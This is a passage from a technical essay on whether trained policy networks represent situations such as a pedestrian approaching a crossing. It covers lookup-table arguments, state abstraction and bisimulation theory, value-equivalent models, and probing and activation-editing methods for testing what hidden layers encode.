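Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argues that a literal lookup table, with a separate entry for every input, is impractical. With $n$ independent on-off sensors there are $2^n$ possible situations, and with $a$ on-off actions there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ possible tables. At most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$ different circuits can be built from $g$ logic gates. To match the number of tables, $g$ must grow roughly as fast as $2^n$, so most tables have no compact circuit. With 256 possible grey levels for each pixel, the Atari network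 has $2^{225{,}792}$ possible inputs.

Ginsberg extended this criticism to Pengi, as a system that approximates such a table. Chapman replied that the argument applies to arbitrary functions and would also prove that vision is impossible. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 situations. Chapman's program Blockhead solves the more general problem of copying any given stack of blocks. The demonstration used 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a control circuit of 152 gates.

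The circuit gets by with a few visual markers that it can move around the scene. To find the stack it has to copy, it puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and back up by one block, and then jumps it to the right until there are no more blocks. It puts a second marker on another block with the same label, and a third at the top of whatever is piled on that block. If the second and third markers coincide, the block is free to move. Everything without a marker is invisible to the circuit. (Chapman admits to a shortcut of his own: the visual system read the positions of the blocks from the program's data and not from pixels.)

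Blockhead shows that a policy can be compact without a world model, but Blockhead achieves this by using relations such as "same label as" and "on top of". An explanation of a network's success that doesn't involve relations has to assume that the network's memory generalises in some other way, most plausibly by how similar the images look.

Such a memory should behave differently from situation assessment in configurations that never occurred in training. A literal table has no entry for them. A memory based on appearance chooses the action that went with the most similar image, so it should fail when a small visual change calls for a different action, such as when the pedestrian has turned around, or when a familiar situation looks unfamiliar. A policy that represents the relation should handle both cases. Experiments that alter the environment have shown that some agents rely on shortcuts,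 but one failure does not show that an agent represents nothing. Pengi, for example, represents relations, yet Chapman concedes that it cannot detect certain kinds of novel situation.

Ginsberg did not object to approximate tables for tasks such as video games, which he regarded as non-cognitive. He suggested that behaviour is cognitive if the agent can improve it by spending more mental effort. The Atari network does the same amount of computation for every decision, so it fails this test however well it scores. But this is a test of deliberation, and an agent can assess a situation without deliberating, as drivers do when they see at a glance that a pedestrian is about to step out.

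### Propositions about particular inputs

Salfinger cites a conjecture that neural networks have a "propositional fixation". In propositional logic, every statement is an indivisible unit that is either true or false. "Pedestrian 1 is approaching crossing 1" and "pedestrian 2 is approaching crossing 1" are separate units, and nothing learned about the first carries over to the second. First-order logic has variables, so the single rule "brake if any pedestrian $x$ is approaching any crossing $y$ ahead" covers every case. If a network is limited to propositions, it has to learn the right response for each combination separately. An image of 84 by 84 pixels has nearly 50 million possible pairs of positions for one pedestrian and one crossing.

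The small pedestrian network from the previous section has this weakness. Its unit $c = \max(0, 2 - |x|)$ relates the pedestrian to the crossing on only one stretch of road, because the crossing's location is a constant in the formula. If we move the crossing eight metres along the path, a pedestrian standing in the middle of it is at $x = 8$. Both $c$ and $f$ are then zero, and the car drives on.

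We can repair this by adding the position $q$ of the crossing's centre as an input and using

$$c = \max(0,\; 2 - |x - q|), \qquad f = \max(0,\; 2 - |p - q|).$$

These units respond to the pedestrian's position relative to the crossing, wherever the crossing is, so a standard network can express the relation for one pedestrian and one crossing. For several pedestrians, it needs a copy of the same units for each one. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the copies will match, which is one reason some researchers build networks that compare objects pair by pair.

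The propositional objection is therefore more about learning than about what a network can compute. An image contains a limited number of objects, so a large enough circuit could handle all their combinations without variables. A smaller circuit may also be enough, as Blockhead and Pengi suggest. Their circuits have no variables, but "the bee that is chasing me" can apply to any bee because the visual system picks out the right one. Chapman and Agre designed that mechanism by hand, whereas a trained network would have to learn something equivalent from reward.

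### The pedestrian network as a reflex

We can also describe the original pedestrian network without mentioning projection at all. With $x_0$ for the earlier position, the projected position is $p = x + 4(x - x_0) = 5x - 4x_0$. The car therefore brakes if

$$-2 < x < 2 \quad\text{or}\quad -2 < 5x - 4x_0 < 2.$$

This policy is a reflex with two inputs. It does not represent whether anything is approaching or what will happen in the next two seconds. A lookup table with about 40,000 entries, covering each position from −10 to 10 metres in steps of 10 centimetres, would produce the same braking, apart from rounding.

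The reflex description fully accounts for when the car brakes, but it omits how the network reaches its decision, which matters as soon as something changes. If we force $f$ to zero, the car still brakes for the pedestrian on the crossing but no longer for the one approaching it. No single entry in the table has that effect. If the camera starts to deliver frames one second apart instead of half a second, changing one weight from 4 to 2 restores the two-second projection, whereas the table needs many new entries. If an engineer wants the car to sound its horn only for people already on the crossing, a new output can use $c$ as it is. The table contains no such quantity, although it produces the same braking.

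## The case that the network keeps only what reward requires

The small pedestrian network computes two numbers, $c$ for a pedestrian who is inside the crossing now and $f$ for one who will be inside in two seconds, but its output uses only their sum. A network that learned the sum directly would earn just as much reward. The third answer is that trained networks tend to keep only the distinctions that reward requires. On this view, they do sort inputs into situations, but those situations match the categories a person would name only where the reward depends on those categories.

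### What an abstraction can preserve

The theory of state abstraction makes this idea precise. An abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns every state to a group, and an agent that uses it treats all states in a group as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five kinds of abstraction by what each preserves. Albers (2020) gives their definitions in *Learning What to Attend to*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The five kinds are listed here from coarse to fine, where $Q^*$ is the value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

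| Abstraction | Two states may share a group only if they have the same |
|---|---|
| $\pi^*$ | best action |
| $a^*$ | best action, with the same value |
| $Q^*$ | optimal value for every action |
| $Q^\pi$ | value for every action under every policy |
| Model | expected reward for every action, and probability of moving to each group |

An abstraction that meets one of these conditions also meets all the coarser ones. The conditions only forbid mergers. For the $Q^*$ abstraction, for example,

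$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a) \text{ for every action } a,$$

but states with equal values may still sit in separate groups.

The coarsest of the five abstractions groups states that have the same best action. It can represent the best policy, but an agent using it cannot always learn that policy, because the grouped states can differ in value and the agent needs to tell them apart when deciding whether to enter one. With the other four abstractions, standard learning methods reach an optimal policy under suitable conditions. Albers reports that of these four, only the $a^*$ abstraction usefully reduced the number of states in Li and colleagues' four test problems, which had 400 to 1,024 states.

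### The crossing with two actions and with three

Suppose a collision gives a reward of −10, hard braking gives −1 for lost time, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the car drives on when a pedestrian is on the crossing, the pedestrian gets clear one time in ten, so the expected reward is −9. If the pedestrian is approaching, driving on gives 0 now and −10 at the next step, when the pedestrian will be in front of the car and no action can prevent a collision. After discounting, this is also worth −9. If the pedestrian is leaving, driving on gives 0. Gentle braking gives only −0.5, but it stops the car one step later than hard braking.

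| Pedestrian | Brake hard | Brake gently | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the crossing | −1 | −9.5 | −9 |
| Approaching | −1 | −0.5 | −9 |
| Leaving | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the car can only brake hard or drive on, the middle column is removed and the first two rows are the same. The $\pi^*$, $a^*$ and $Q^*$ abstractions can then merge "on the crossing" with "approaching". The $Q^\pi$ abstraction can too, since nothing the car does later changes the outcome. Only the model abstraction has to separate them, because the collision comes at once in one case and a step later in the other.

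Once the car can also choose how hard to brake, each row has a different best action, although the camera images are the same as before. Even the coarsest abstraction must then keep all three rows separate.

How much a network has to keep also depends on what it outputs. If pedestrians on the crossing never got clear, driving on would be worth −10 with a pedestrian on the crossing and −9 with one approaching. A network that estimates a value for every action, like the Atari network, would have to separate the two cases to get both values right. A network that outputs only the better action would not have to, because the same action is better in both cases.

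### Bisimulation and its metric

Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probabilities of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Merging all bisimilar states gives the coarsest possible model abstraction. Merging discards the colour of a pedestrian's coat, which affects neither the rewards nor where anybody goes next, but keeps everything that affects any future reward.

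Exact equivalence is rare outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions are no help in environments where no two situations are quite alike. Two approaching pedestrians whose speeds differ by a centimetre per second are not bisimilar if that changes the chance of a collision at all. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance:

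$$d(s, s') = \max_a \Big[(1-\gamma)\,\big|R(s,a) - R(s',a)\big| + \gamma\, T_K(d)\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the distribution over next states. $T_K(d)$ is the Kantorovich or earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If transitions are deterministic, it is the distance between the two next states. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. Bisimilar states end up at distance zero. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, and for a maze with 500 states it took Albers several days on a computing cluster.

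For the crossing with two actions, we can calculate the distances by hand. We call the moment before an unavoidable collision "imminent" and the state after the encounter "over". Every action in "imminent" gives a reward of −10 and leads to "over", so these two states are 0.1 × 10 = 1 apart. With a pedestrian on the crossing or one approaching it, braking has the same result. Driving on gives rewards that differ by 9 and leads to "over" in one case and "imminent" in the other, so the distance between the two situations is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Each is only 0.9 from the situation where the pedestrian is leaving.

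The metric thus puts the two cases that call for braking further from each other than either is from the case that does not. Measured by the largest difference in optimal action values, the two braking cases are 0 apart and each is 9 from the leaving pedestrian. Because the two measures can give opposite results about which situations are alike, researchers can test which one a trained layer matches.

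### Models that only have to get values right

A similar idea exists for agents that plan with a model of their environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask how accurate such a model must be if the agent uses it only to compute values. A model here is a reward function and a transition function. Planning with it means repeatedly applying the Bellman operator,

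$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

where the policy $\pi$ chooses $a$, the model supplies $r$ and $s'$, and $v$ is any function that assigns numbers to states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every $\pi$ and $v$ in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about what happens. Suppose driving on always leads to a near miss, to which $v$ assigns −5. A model that predicts a collision (−10) half the time and a clear road (0) the other half gives the same update as the true model, although it never predicts a near miss. Adding a second function that is 1 for near misses and 0 for everything else exposes the error, because the function's expected value at the next state is 1 under the true model and 0 under the false one.

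Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks in this way as policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left. With $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the transition models that still fit have at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. A model with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free numbers. Two policies and three functions leave up to 140 of them open, and it takes ten functions to fix them all.

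They also show that a model of limited size, fitted to predict transitions as accurately as possible, may fail to be value equivalent even when another model of the same size would be. Modeling irrelevant details accurately can use up capacity needed for the relevant ones. The theorem is about explicit models, so it doesn't directly describe a policy network, but it shows how little a single set of values reveals about an environment.

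### What different training targets push for

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging State and History Representations* that training a value network end to end can produce a $Q^*$ abstraction as a by-product. As shown earlier, training draws together inputs with equal action values, which pushes the network towards the coarser abstractions in the table. This pressure is weak, however, because the loss does not penalise surplus distinctions. Even raw pixels, which keep every input distinct, satisfy the $Q^*$ condition.

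Researchers can encourage a network to keep more than reward requires by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra prediction task that shares the policy's hidden layers. Ni and colleagues compare two such tasks. In one, the network uses its current activations $z$ and the action to predict its next latent state, the activations $z'$ that the next input will produce. In the other, it predicts the next observation. They prove that a representation that supports predicting rewards and observations also supports predicting rewards and latent states, provided the network can update it step by step. They also prove that a representation that supports predicting rewards and latent states preserves the optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse.

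The crossing example shows how latent prediction makes a network keep more detail. Suppose the two-action network gives "on the crossing" and "approaching" the same activations $z$. Driving on leads to "over" from one and to "imminent" from the other. These next states have different values, so their activations must differ, and no single prediction from $z$ can be right for both. To satisfy the loss, the network must therefore give the two pedestrians different activations. It can still discard the coat, because the next latent state need not contain it, whereas a network that predicts the next camera image must keep it.

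It doesn't need to predict rewards separately. Ni and colleagues show that accurate values and latent predictions already determine the expected reward:

$$R(z, a) = Q(z, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z', a')\big].$$

For driving on, this gives −9 − 0 = −9 when a pedestrian is on the crossing and −9 − 0.9 × (−10) = 0 when one is approaching, matching the original rewards.

A network trained on latent prediction can predict perfectly by giving every input the same activations. The usual remedy is to treat the target $z'$ as fixed during each update, so that training can improve the prediction but cannot change the target to match it. When Ni and colleagues left out this step in simulated robots with 50 latent units, the activations collapsed into far fewer independent directions and the agents received less reward.

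With the remedy in place, agents that predicted latent states clearly outperformed those trained on reward alone on most of the robots. The researchers then added between 16 and 256 inputs of pure noise. Agents that predicted observations deteriorated faster than those that predicted latent states, as expected, because they also had to predict the noise. But agents trained on reward alone did even worse, which surprised the researchers because keeping noise doesn't help a network earn reward. It seems that a network trained only on reward can be slow to discard information it doesn't need.

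On 20 small maze tasks with a limited field of view and a reward only for finishing, predicting observations worked best, followed by predicting latent states, then reward alone. The reward-only network also used fewer independent directions as training went on, which fits a drift towards coarser groups. None of these tasks used camera images, though, and the experiments measured scores and the number of directions in use, so they do not show which situations a layer represented differently.

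A world model elsewhere in the agent does not necessarily refine the policy either. In most traditional model-based agents, the value network shares no layers with the world model, so Ni and colleagues class these agents with model-free ones, at the $Q^*$ level.

### Hidden layers compared with the ideal

Albers directly measured how close hidden layers come to these abstractions. The networks were small deep Q-networks with one or three hidden layers of 1 to 50 units, trained on four mazes. In the smaller of two "Gridworld" mazes, the agent stood on one of nine squares, faced one of four directions, and could move forward or turn. Each input also contained an irrelevant number with five possible values, which made 180 states. After every training episode, Albers compared all pairs of states, correlating the distance between their activations with their bisimulation distance and, separately,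 with the difference in their optimal values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the layer's distances exactly matched the measure they were compared with.

Training went through three overlapping phases. The network first grouped states by the reward they would bring in the next step, and this horizon grew by one step each time the program refreshed the older copy of the network that supplies the targets. Meanwhile, its layers moved closer to the bisimulation ideal, the hidden layer more so than the input or output. Finally, the network grouped states increasingly by their optimal values. In the nine-square maze with 50 hidden units, the correlation with optimal values ended near 1 in both layers, while the correlation with bisimulation fell. No network in any experiment reached the bisimulation ideal exactly.

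This looks like good evidence for the third answer, because the network developed a finer description of its environment and then lost part of it. In these mazes, however, states have equal optimal values exactly when they are bisimilar, so both standards group the states identically and differ only in how far apart the groups should lie. In a larger maze on an 8 by 8 grid, where even those distances were similar, the correlation with bisimulation kept rising to the end of training. Albers therefore built a version of the nine-square maze with extra states that had the same values as existing ones but different outcomes. There too, the layers became more like the bisimulation ideal in the middle phase, so the finer description was not just a side effect of sorting states by value.

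The distinctions a hidden layer kept also depended on its size and the form of the input. Layers barely large enough for the task came closest to a $Q^*$ abstraction, and larger ones kept more distinctions than the task required. In the nine-square maze, a network with a separate input unit for each square and direction learned the best policy with fewer than five hidden units. When the input was a pair of coordinates and a direction, the network needed more than 20, and its hidden layer still grouped states by their position on the grid. A single layer could not regroup them by value without also merging states that had to stay distinct. Using three hidden layers did not help, although in principle it could have.

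These results are hard to apply to the Atari network. Its last hidden layer has far more units than the network has outputs, which suggests plenty of spare capacity. But the network also has to represent vastly more states, and in Albers's mazes, having more states made the hidden layer shift towards representing values sooner. The robot-arm study by McInroe and colleagues did use images, but the reward in that task rises as the gripper gets closer to the object, so the grouping by reward in the study's plots could equally be a grouping by the relation between gripper and object.

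### Whether the claim could be wrong

Part of the third answer is true by definition. An optimal policy must respond differently to situations that require different actions, so we learn nothing new by finding that it separates them. The claim that the network keeps *only* these distinctions could be false, because a network could act optimally and still represent details that don't affect which action is best.

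The strict form of this claim is probably false. Albers's larger networks kept distinctions that reward did not require, and the networks that Ni and colleagues trained on reward alone handled noise poorly. Zhou and colleagues' results for Breakout and Pong are also evidence against it. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that training moves a network towards the distinctions that reward requires, and moves it further when capacity is limited. Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that information about irrelevant variables fades during training also supports this weaker claim.

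Even the weaker form is hard to test unless its defenders say in advance what they mean by "requires", because otherwise they could choose whichever meaning fits the result. Choosing the best action, estimating the action values ($Q^*$) and predicting future rewards each require a different amount of detail. If a trained driving network represented "on the crossing" and "approaching" differently when their action values were equal, that would count against the $Q^*$ version of the claim but not against the version based on predicting future rewards.

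The two-action crossing would be a fair test if the $Q^*$ version were fixed in advance. Researchers could train several networks until their action values were accurate, then measure the distance between the two cases in each hidden layer and compare it with the distance in the same network before training. If the distance did not shrink, even in small networks trained with weight decay, the claim would be hard to defend.

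They could also freeze the hidden layers and train a new output that includes gentle braking. If the last hidden layer has merged the two pedestrians, no choice of output weights can give them different responses. Albers ran a similar test on the nine-square maze, changing its rewards, its transitions or both, then freezing the trained hidden layer and training a new output layer. When the transitions changed, networks whose hidden layers were closer to a $Q^*$ abstraction ended with larger errors. Adding an auxiliary loss during the original training to push the hidden layer towards bisimulation distances reduced those errors for all but the smallest networks.

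The crossing would be a harder test than Albers's altered mazes, where states that had equal values before the change still had equal values afterwards. The new task therefore never required a distinction that the old one had made unnecessary. Small hidden layers also give a new output fewer inputs, whatever those layers represent, which may account for some of the difference.

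## What would show that a layer represents a situation

Suppose a small classifier, trained on the hidden activations of a driving network, correctly identifies whether a pedestrian is approaching in 95% of frames. People who accept this result can still disagree about what it shows. A defender of implicit assessment will take it as evidence that the layer represents the situation. A sceptic will reply that the camera frames already contained the pedestrian's movement, so any network that did not discard this information would give the same result. Someone who thinks networks keep only what reward requires will say the activations had to differ because approaching and leaving pedestrians call for different actions.

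Part of the disagreement is about what "represents" means. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed for networks that process language. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For a policy, we can turn these criteria into five tests, which the table lists roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

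| Test | What counts as a pass | Example at the crossing | How a network could pass without representing the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | A simple classifier recovers the situation better from the layer than from the input | Recognising "approaching" | The classifier does the work |
| Similarity | Different inputs from one situation give similar activations | Red coat or blue coat | The inputs merely have equal action values |
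| Persistence | The information remains when the sensor signal has gone | A pedestrian behind a van | The car's low speed gives it away |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes the action as the real change would | Switching "leaving" to "approaching" makes the car brake | Any disturbance makes the car brake |
| Error | The activations are sometimes wrong, and behaviour follows them | The car drives on past an approaching pedestrian whom the layer represents as leaving | The classifier has detected the coming action |

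Salfinger adopts Barwise and Perry's definition of a situation as objects in relations. A test of comprehension therefore needs a variable that describes a relation, such as whether the pedestrian is approaching the crossing. A layer that contains only the pedestrian's position would count only as perception.

### Training a probe

The classifier in the example is a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ and turns it into a probability:

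$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot h + b)}}.$$

The researcher runs the finished policy in a simulator, records $h$ at every step, and takes the true label $y$ from the simulator (1 for "approaching", 0 otherwise). The policy's own weights stay fixed. For each recorded step, training changes the probe's weights by

$$\Delta u = -\eta\,(\hat y - y)\,h, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,(\hat y - y).$$

If a pedestrian is approaching and the probe gives a probability of only 0.3, the update adds $0.7\,\eta h$ to $u$, and similar activations will then get a higher score.

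The researcher measures accuracy on episodes that the probe was not trained on. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained on 70% of the episodes and tested on the other 30%, without splitting any episode between the two sets. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe trained on one frame and tested on the next could succeed just by recognising the frame.

Accuracy alone can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Allchin therefore reports a recovery score,

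$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority rate}}{1 - \text{majority rate}},$$

where the majority rate is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer. If no pedestrian is approaching in 80% of frames, an accuracy of 95% gives a recovery of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. An accuracy of 82% sounds respectable but gives only 0.1.

The policy's driving also affects the result, because it determines which frames the probe is given. A car that always slows down early will produce few frames with a pedestrian close by. Allchin repeated the probing on random play to check for such effects.

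### Why a layer cannot add information

Let $S$ be the situation, $X$ everything the network has received and $H$ the activations of a layer. The mutual information $I(S;X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces our uncertainty about $S$. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(S;H) \le I(S;X).$$

To see why, we split the information that $X$ and $H$ jointly carry about $S$ in two ways:

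$$I(S;X) + I(S;H \mid X) = I(S;H) + I(S;X \mid H).$$

The network computes $H$ from $X$, so once we know $X$, $H$ adds no information about $S$ and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, which gives the inequality.

A probe can therefore do better on a hidden layer than on the pixels because the layer has put existing information into a form the probe can use, not because it has added any. In the small pedestrian network, the inputs are the pedestrian's positions in two frames, which are (−3.0, −2.5) for approaching, (0, 0.5) for on the crossing and (2.5, 3.0) for leaving. These points lie on a straight line with "on the crossing" in the middle. A linear probe's score can only rise or fall steadily along a line, so no linear probe on the input can separate the middle case from the other two. The hidden unit $c$ is 1.5 for a pedestrian on the crossing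 and 0 for the others, so a single threshold on $c$ can separate them.

Yet $c$ carries less information than the input. If the three cases are equally likely, the input provides $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits about which case holds. The unit provides only 0.92 bits, because it has the same value for approaching and leaving.

The sceptic is right that the information was in the camera frames, but what the layer represents depends on the form of the information and whether the network uses it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, makes a similar distinction. It adds that a convenient format may not be enough if the information never reaches the parts of the system that produce behaviour. A linear probe is a reasonable test of whether the format is convenient. Each unit in the next layer also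 begins with a weighted sum of the same activations, so that layer could read anything a linear probe can.

### What a probe has to beat

The natural baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the raw input. A second baseline is a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network, the same control used for the plots of activations, because a linear probe may decode more from random features than from pixels.

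Neither comparison shows how much the probe has learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a network that turns words into activations. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

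| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores only a tenth of a point higher on the real task but is far better at memorising. The control can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

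For a driving network, we could divide the road into small squares, give each square a random label, and train a probe to recover the label of the square where the pedestrian stands. This control assumes that high accuracy on random labels must come from the probe, but the activations may also help, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out for the original version. If a layer encodes the pedestrian's exact position, the labels are easier to recover, and the probe looks unselective because the layer is informative. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the layer lacks the variable.

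Controls should also test for the specific shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied language models, and a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicted the label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that relies on position alone does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Pedestrians may likewise tend to appear at a certain point in an episode, and shuffling labels within each time step would reveal a probe that only tracks the time.

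The more serious confound in a policy is the action. A probe for an approaching pedestrian may detect only that the network is about to brake. To rule this out, we can restrict the test to frames where the car brakes and check whether the probe still separates an approaching pedestrian from one on the crossing. If it does, the layer contains more than the choice of action.

### Different coats and hidden pedestrians

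A probe can succeed by finding one useful direction among 512, even if everything else in the layer varies with the colour of coats. Salfinger's proposed test, that one situation should give one representation, asks for more. One way to measure this is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean distance between activations from the same situation}}{\text{mean distance between activations from different situations}}.$$

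Changing a pedestrian's coat from red to blue may change the raw pixels more than turning the pedestrian around, so the same ratio computed on pixels could exceed 1. In a layer that sorts inputs by situation, the ratio should be well below 1 and lower than in an untrained copy. Without the denominator, a layer with nearly constant activations would also pass.

A low ratio is ambiguous, because training draws together inputs with equal action values whether or not the layer represents the situation. Comparing "approaching" with "on the crossing" in the two-action car is more informative, since the values are equal but the situations differ. A high ratio is also inconclusive, because a layer could represent both the situation and the coat, and the rest of the network might not use the coat. A less strict test is to train a probe on pedestrians in red coats and check whether it works for pedestrians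 in blue ones.

Testing whether the layer retains past information answers the sceptic's objection about the camera frames. If two episodes have identical current frames, but in one a pedestrian has just walked behind a parked van, a probe on those frames can't distinguish the episodes better than chance. Any success on the hidden layer must then come from something the network has retained. The researcher also has to give the car the same speed in both episodes, because a difference in speed could reveal that the pedestrian had been visible.

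A network that passes this test may still have stored only its last view of the pedestrian. If she walks at one metre per second and has been out of sight for two seconds, an up-to-date state should place her two metres from where she was last seen. We can check this with a probe trained only on visible pedestrians. If the probe also gives the right position for hidden pedestrians, the network updates their position and stores it in the same format as for visible ones.

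### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

None of these measurements shows that the policy uses the information. Saliency maps show which pixels affect the output, but explanations based on them often go untested. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about trained agents based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

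Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents with the Atari network's design. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects, and redrew the saliency maps after each change. In Breakout, a map showed high saliency at the tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. But when they mirrored the bricks, the high saliency did not move with the tunnel, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

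In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Resetting the score or replacing it with random numbers made the agent play worse, often because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The saliency of enemies had almost no relation to their distance from the agent, even when the researchers moved them. This counts against a third explanation, that the agent watches for nearby enemies.

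One reason for these failures is that the maps come from blurring, masking or recolouring pixels, which creates images the game would not produce. A map also shows where the network is sensitive but not what it responds to. If saliency is high on a pedestrian, the network may be responding to her coat, her position or her approach. The Amidar experiment changed the score and measured the effect on play, so it is better evidence that an agent can depend on the score than Zahavy and colleagues' saliency maps for Breakout.

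### Changing the activations

An intervention applies the same idea inside the network. The researcher changes the activations of one layer, lets the later layers run as usual, and observes the action. If a linear probe gives the score $s = u\cdot h + b$, the smallest change that moves the score to a target $s^*$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{s^* - s}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u.$$

For example, suppose a score of −2 means "leaving", +2 means "approaching", and $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is 4. The researcher adds $u$ to the activations once, which raises the score from −2 to +2. If the rest of the network uses this variable, the car should brake. If the layer contains the variable but nothing downstream uses it, the car drives on even though the probe's score has changed.

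Another method, activation patching, copies activations from a second run in which the pedestrian really is approaching. This guards against mistaking a badly chosen edit for a failure of the network. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in world models, which predict future observations instead of choosing actions. Patching in activations computed from the real observation improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and did better than the best of ten fitted editing methods in eight of them. So when a fitted edit has no effect, the right edit to the same layer may still work.

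A change in behaviour also needs controls, because any disturbance to the network may make the car brake. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, compared their edits with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. For the car, edits should work in both directions, making it brake for a leaving pedestrian and drive on past an approaching one. An edit to the coat's colour should have no effect. The two situations must also call for different actions, because switching "approaching" to "on the crossing" reveals nothing if the car brakes for both. Similar edits have redirected the plans of agents trained on Sokoban.

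The complaint about saliency maps also applies to editing activations, since an edit can produce activations that no input would cause. Patching a whole layer avoids this problem in a network without memory, because the activations come from a real run. Patching only part of a layer may combine values that never occur together.

### Whether the intervention test is circular

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection, that treating an agent's consistent responses to interventions as proof of a model "risks circular reasoning". To pass the intervention test, an agent has to behave appropriately after an edit, as if the world had changed. But an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Assuming that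 the agent will respond consistently is therefore close to assuming that it has such a model. Richens and colleagues also doubt that probing can show where a model is located. Because a researcher supplies the labels and trains the probe, the model might be in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

The best reply is that experimenters do not have to assume a consistent response, because they measure it and may find none. Allchin edited five policies trained on the same task, and in two of them the edit produced the predicted action no more often than a random edit of the same size. In Liu and Chen's world model, edits to an object's velocity passed the controls, but edits to its position did not. These differences would be hard to explain if the test presupposed its own result.

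The theorem also concerns good performance across many changes to the environment, whereas a few edits at one crossing show only that one internal variable affects one choice. That is enough to conclude that the policy uses the variable, without assuming that the agent has a causal model. The objection does count against the further claim that the agent has a causal model of traffic.

Editing a layer's activations gives evidence about where a situation is represented that a probe cannot. The probe supplies the direction of the edit, but the policy's later layers produce the action. The reasoning is circular only if the researcher tries many directions, keeps one that makes the car brake, and then names it "approaching". It is better to choose the direction from labelled episodes first, then test its effect on behaviour in new ones. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by working from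 the agent's actions alone. Probing might still find knowledge that their method, as they concede, can miss because the agent uses it badly.

### Errors that behaviour follows

The mistakes a policy makes without any edit provide similar evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that almost implements a known algorithm but treats two different inputs as the same. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the inputs, which helps explain why its output is wrong.

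Suppose we have 1,000 frames with an approaching pedestrian, and in 50 of them the probe reads "leaving". If the probe were misreading the layer, the car should brake in those 50 frames about as often as in the rest. If the car drives on in 40 of the 50 but in only 19 of the other 950, its behaviour follows the state of the layer rather than that of the road. But the probe may again have detected only the decision to drive on. Taking the reading several steps earlier, while the pedestrian is still behind the van, reduces that risk.

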